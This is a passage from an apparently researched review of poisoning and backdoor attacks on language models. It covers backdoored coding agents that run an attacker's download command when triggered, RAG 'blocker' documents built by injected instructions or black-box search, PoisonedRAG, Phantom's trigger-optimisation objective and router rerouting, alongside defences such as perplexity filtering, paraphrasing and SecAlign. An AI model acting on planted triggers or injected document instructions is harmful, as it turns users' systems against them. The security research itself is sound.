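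This partly supports the claim that victims are unlikely to notice. But the developers were doing short exercises, and nobody reviewed their code afterwards, as a colleague might at a company.

### How many documents does an attacker need?

Schuster and colleagues planted at least 800 files among 2,800 repositories. Modern language models train on far more data. If an attacker had to supply a fixed share of it, the attack would become impractical as models grew.

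In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models generally received more data, at about 20 tokens per parameter, as is common practice. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the phrase.

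They measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. Larger models seem to learn more from each example, which offsets the smaller share of poisoned data.

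The team found the same pattern when they poisoned a later stage of training, teaching Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

Souly and colleagues used 250 files to make models produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and to measure. Their result does not show that 250 files could make a leading model recommend ECB. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

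### Coding agents

Programmers now often use agents, which edit files and run commands with little supervision, so a harmful suggestion may take effect before anyone can reject it.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether the effects of poisoned public text could persist in such an agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned, and then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a target company's computers. When triggered, the agent was meant to produce a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program.

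The largest model produced this command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts, and the smallest did so for 13.1%. The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted had mostly faded after further training, so a backdoor tied to a specific trigger may last longer than a general leaning. The wording of the poison also mattered, since documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose gave the 92.7%, while examples of an agent following it gave only 3.2%. *You Autocomplete Me* also used examples as its poison.

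Here, a 0.1% share was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as were needed for gibberish, the largest model produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts. Hu and colleagues ran this test once, using a trigger of rare characters that had worked much less well from the start (10.5% with the full amount of poison). Still, the result suggests that a more complex behaviour, or one that has to survive later training, needs far more poison. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poison could teach an agent to write subtle flaws suited to each program, and cite *You Autocomplete Me* (2021) as an example of that threat.

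In other work from 2026, the attacker controls the model. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, used a programmer's formatting style as the trigger, and their poisoned model wrote code with a chosen weakness in up to 95% of cases. They say Schuster and colleagues' backdoor lacks stealth because it activated whenever a programmer used encryption. That is true of the untargeted attack, but they overlook the targeted one, which resembles their own.

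In *Kerkoporta* (2026), Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained open models to run a harmful command when an agent came across a keyword, for instance in a file it was reading. Further training on clean coding tasks restored most of the ability the models had lost but left the backdoor in place. However, the attack needed a high proportion of poisoned examples. It never worked on unfamiliar repositories when the poisoned examples numbered up to 10% of the clean ones. At 50%, it worked in 84% to 95% of trials. A quarter of the final training set was poisoned at that level, counting the matched clean copies Syros and colleagues added. Someone who trains and publishes a model can easily arrange that, but it is almost certainly out of reach for someone who can only add files to public repositories.

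## 2022–2026: attacking systems that look up documents

Schuster's later work studied systems that take in other people's data while they run, whereas poisoned training data has no effect until someone trains a model on it. *Learned-Database Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2022) examined databases in which machine learning replaces hand-written components. For example, a learned index predicts a record's position from patterns in the data, while an ordinary index finds the record by following fixed rules. When several customers share such a component, one customer's data can affect how it works for the others.

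The team built three attacks on systems of this kind. One recovered past queries from a database. Another let a user work out the distribution of other users' keys (the values that identify records) by timing searches for their own. The third, a poisoning attack, made an index's memory use grow exponentially and crashed it within seconds. Schuster and colleagues consider data leakage inherent in any learned component that several parties share.

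The crash attack made a whole index unavailable. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran and colleagues describe a narrower attack on RAG systems, which look up documents before they answer. They planted a document that stopped a system from answering one chosen question. They call the attack jamming and the document a blocker.

### One document among five

| | Shafran and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|
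| What they can write | One document, which they can edit as often as they like |
| What they know | The exact wording of the question, but not the embedding, the language model or the other documents |
| Access to the system | They can ask it questions and read the answers |
| When the effect appears | Once the system has indexed the document and someone asks the question |
| Who is affected | Anyone who asks that question |

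This attack involves no training. It is difficult because the attacker cannot remove or change anyone else's documents. If the system fetches five documents, the model usually still sees four genuine ones, which may well contain the answer, so the blocker has to influence the model's response more than they do.

A business owner might use a blocker to keep bad reviews out of an automatic summary, or an employee might use one to hide customer complaints. An attacker could realistically know the exact question if a company runs the same questionnaire over its documents every month, but this is less realistic for a chatbot, whose users write their own questions.

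Jamming is an availability attack that works by damaging the integrity of the document store. The system continues to answer other questions normally. In the tests, it never retrieved a blocker for a question the blocker was not meant for.

### Three ways to cause a refusal

Shafran and colleagues built each blocker document from two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to block the answer. The first part is the question itself, since no text has an embedding closer to the question's. This put over 97% of blockers among the five retrieved documents, even though one store held 2.6 million documents from Wikipedia and the other held 8.8 million from the web.

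The rest of the document has to make the model refuse to answer. The team aimed for refusals on three grounds: the documents lack the necessary information, an answer might be harmful, or an answer would be false or misleading. They compared three ways of writing this part of the document.

The simplest method is prompt injection, which hides an instruction in text that the model will read. Here the instruction was to ignore the other documents and give the refusal. The method needs no computation and the instruction reads like normal English, but the attack fails if the model has learned not to follow instructions found in documents.

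An attacker can also have a second language model write a passage that would lead a reader to the refusal. The team used GPT-4 Turbo, which sometimes declined to help. When they switched to Claude 3 Opus, the success rate fell by half on average. In the examples they give, Claude 3 Opus wrote an ordinary description of the subject, which did not prevent an answer.

The team's own method is a black-box search, which uses only the system's answers. It starts with 50 meaningless tokens. In each round, it picks one position at random, tries 32 replacement tokens, and asks the system the question once for each version. A separate embedding model, chosen by the attacker, measures how close each answer is to the desired refusal, and the search keeps the best version. It stops when the system says it doesn't know, when 100 rounds pass without a change, or after 1,000 rounds. The finished text is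 gibberish and contains no instruction.

### What the search would cost

The search took about 160 rounds on average, with 32 trial versions per round, or about 5,120 versions for each blocker. On the team's own machines, a round took about 8 seconds with the smaller models, so making a blocker took roughly 20 minutes.

An attacker on a real site would have to save each version, wait for the system to index it, and then ask the question. Testing 5,120 versions this way would take three and a half days if the system re-indexed every minute, or seven months if it re-indexed every hour. Posting many versions at once would not help much, because the system would fetch several of them together and the attacker could not tell which one had caused the answer. A review site might also notice thousands of edits to the same review.

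Shafran and colleagues leave attacks that use fewer queries to future work. The obvious way to reduce queries is to run the search on a private copy of the system, but then the attacker has to guess which language model the real system uses.

### How often it worked

The team counted a question as jammed if the system answered it before they planted the blocker and failed to answer it afterwards. They left out questions the clean system could not answer, which made up between 7% and 51% of the questions. GPT-4 judged whether each response counted as an answer, and it agreed with a human in over 90% of the cases the team checked.

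The table gives one group of results, from tests that used the Wikipedia store, an embedding model called Contriever, and the refusal that cites a lack of information.

| Language model | Injected instruction | Text by GPT-4 | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 87% | 47% | 61% |
| Llama-2-13B | 87% | 47% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 53% | 67% |
| Vicuna-7B | 77% | 28% | 45% |
| Vicuna-13B | 86% | 20% | 50% |
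| Mistral-7B | 82% | 29% | 34% |

The plain instruction did best here on every model. With the refusal that cites false information, the search did better than the instruction on four of the six models. Across all stores, embeddings and refusals, the search jammed 28% to 73% of questions. Its main advantage over an instruction is that defences against instructions have nothing to detect.

Even without optimisation, a document made of the question and 50 filler tokens jammed 22% to 24% of questions on Llama-2-7B, though none on Vicuna-7B. Planting three blocker documents for the same question worked less well than planting one, probably because the team had optimised each separately and their effects conflicted.

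Blockers made for one model rarely worked on another. Among the six models, the highest success rate was 19%, and many were below 5%. On three of the models, the team also tried the question followed by random words, which worked about as often as the transferred blockers. The search therefore seems to find weaknesses specific to one model. On eight larger or proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, transferred blockers worked at most 13% of the time. The team also ran the search directly against three proprietary models, with ten questions each. It jammed three questions on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

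These models all date from 2023 and 2024. The results show that several model families had the weakness at that time, but don't reliably indicate how often a blocker would work on the leading models of late 2026.

### Are "safer" models easier to jam?

Shafran and colleagues report that models with higher safety scores are more vulnerable to jamming. They suggest, plausibly, that a model that has learned to avoid harmful answers refuses more readily, and that a blocker exploits this.

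The evidence is thin, however. Their main comparison uses DecodingTrust, a set of safety tests, and covers only three models, each with 7 billion parameters. Llama-2-7B had the highest trustworthiness score and was the easiest to jam. Mistral's safety score came from a different version than the one they attacked.

They also looked at three other benchmarks and concluded that their safety scores do not correlate with resistance to jamming. Yet one of them, ALERT, ranks Llama-2-7B as safest, then Vicuna-7B, then Mistral, which is also their order from easiest to hardest to jam. This fits the claim that safer models are easier to jam. Some SafetyBench evaluations contradict that claim by rating Llama-2-7B as less safe than both Vicuna models.

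If safety training were the cause, blockers designed to elicit a refusal on grounds of harm should work especially well on Llama-2-7B. Averaged over the two stores and two embeddings, they jammed 67% of questions on that model, compared with 61% for blockers designed to elicit a reply that there isn't enough information. On Mistral, the figures were 36% and 40%. The differences are in the expected direction but small. A better test would compare versions of one model that differ only in their safety training.

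### Defences

Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, clearly separated the search-made blockers from real ones, averaging 291 for the blockers and 16 for the genuine documents. A filter against the 2020 embedding attack, by contrast, also had to discard much of the genuine text. But a perplexity filter would not stop an injected instruction, which reads normally.

Rewording the question was also an effective defense. When GPT-4 Turbo paraphrased each question before the system looked up documents, the attack's success rate fell to between 2% and 16%. Even without an attack, 5% to 14% of questions no longer got an answer after paraphrasing, while 6% to 10% got one that hadn't before. An attacker could try to prepare for several wordings, but the team did not test this. The drop in success rate also suggests that blockers would often fail when people word the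 question differently than the attacker expected.

Fetching ten documents instead of five helped less, reducing the attack's success rate from 66% to 51% on Llama-2-7B and from 39% to 26% on Vicuna-7B.

StruQ and SecAlign are defences against prompt injection. Both mark off the user's instructions from the supplied data and train the model to follow only the instructions. StruQ trains it to give the right response even when the data contains a planted command, and SecAlign also trains it away from the wrong one. The team tested them on 20 questions, so each question is worth 5 percentage points. These are the shares jammed with the refusal that cites a lack of information:

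| Model | Blocker | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Search | 60% | 80% | 15% |
| Llama-7B | Instruction | 45% | 60% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Search | 35% | 40% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Instruction | 55% | 15% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Search | 35% | 50% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Instruction | 70% | 20% | 0% |

StruQ defeated instruction injection on two of the models, but on Llama-7B the instruction worked more often with StruQ than without it. Shafran and colleagues nonetheless write that StruQ defeats instruction injection. SecAlign was effective against both kinds of blocker. The team warns that SecAlign may also make a model ignore legitimate instructions, but did not measure how much it would harm an ordinary RAG system.

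### False answers and trigger words

Two other attacks also plant text in a document store. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) aims to make the system give a false answer the attacker has chosen, for instance that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. In *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024), the planted document is meant to take effect whenever a question contains a certain word, such as a brand name.

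| | Shafran and colleagues | Zou and colleagues | Chaudhari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | No answer | A chosen false answer | Refusals, hostile opinions, leaked documents and others |
| Planted text | One document | Five passages per question | One document |
| Knowledge of the system | None, but the attacker can query it | Nothing about the language model; the embedding model in one version | Both models, in the main experiments |
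| Questions affected | One, in one wording | One | Any that contain the trigger |

The attacker in *PoisonedRAG* never queries the system. Each planted passage is the target question followed by a short text, written by GPT-4, that states the false answer as fact. Writing the text took between one and three calls to GPT-4 on average, whereas making a blocker by search took thousands of trials. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the system gave the false answer to 91% to 99% of the target questions, depending on the document store.

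That is far above the success rate for jamming, but the conditions were much easier. The system fetched five passages and the attacker had planted five, so almost everything the model read was false. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones. Zou and colleagues' results support a milder version of this claim, since success rose with the number of planted passages and became very high once they made up at least four of the five. When Shafran and colleagues used the same method to write a single blocker, it jammed between 1% and 53% of questions.

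False answers in fluent prose were harder to filter out than gibberish. Filtering by perplexity did not reliably separate the planted passages from genuine ones. Paraphrasing the question reduced the attack's success rate only from 97% to 87% on one of the Wikipedia stores. The attack also worked, less often, on an agent that decided when to search, producing the false answer for 52% to 72% of questions.

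*Phantom* needs a document that the system fetches for questions with the trigger and ignores otherwise. The attacker searches for text d that makes this quantity as low as possible:

average over questions q of [ sim(d, q) − sim(d, q + trigger) ]

Here sim is the similarity of two embeddings. Lowering this quantity makes the document less similar to ordinary questions and more similar to the same questions with the trigger added. The attacker then appends a command. If the model does not follow the command, the attacker also adds a string that a second search has optimised to overcome the model's safety training.

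The command alone was enough to cause refusals. Chaudhari and colleagues report success rates of 67% to 100%, but some models often refused without any attack. Gemma-7B declined 57% of questions about Spotify on the clean system and 67% on the poisoned one, so the attack added little. On Vicuna-7B the rate rose from 16% to 100%, which is much stronger evidence that the attack worked. The results for hostile opinions are easier to interpret, because the clean systems never produced the chosen phrase and the poisoned ones produced it in 80% to 96% of cases. Threats were harder to produce, with a success rate of 28%. Chaudhari's team counts a forced refusal as an integrity violation because the attacker has chosen the output, whereas Shafran's team calls it denial of service.

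Shafran and colleagues object that *Phantom* assumes an attacker who knows both models, which is true of its main experiments. But Chaudhari's team also attacked ChatRTX, an NVIDIA program that answers questions about the files on a user's computer, without knowing its embedding model. A single planted file made it express hatred of Xbox when a question mentioned the console. Another made it print the contents of emails it had fetched. The team ran these demonstrations on its own machine and reported no success rate for them. In all three papers, as in *Humpty Dumpty*, the researchers planted the text in their own copies of the data.

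### Attacking the choice of model

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, used a similar search to alter the user's query instead of stored data. A router is a program that estimates how difficult a query is and sends it to a cheap or an expensive language model. The team found short strings that make any query look difficult when a user puts them in front of it. The user can then get the better model at the cheap price, or run up the operator's bill. On four open-source routers whose workings the attacker knew, the strings redirected 73% to 100% of the queries that would have gone to the cheap model. The same strings redirected 79% to 91% on Unify, a commercial router, and raised the cost by a factor of 1.7, but redirected only 15% to 21% on NotDiamond, another commercial router. In one test, a perplexity filter caught 97% of the altered queries, but it caught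 none at the same cut-off after the team made the search aim for normal perplexity as well. Blockers might be able to evade filters in the same way, although a blocker also has to overcome four genuine documents. In *RerouteGuard* (2026), researchers found an average success rate above 80% for three such attacks on four routers, and built a detector that caught almost all of them while wrongly flagging fewer than 4% of normal queries.
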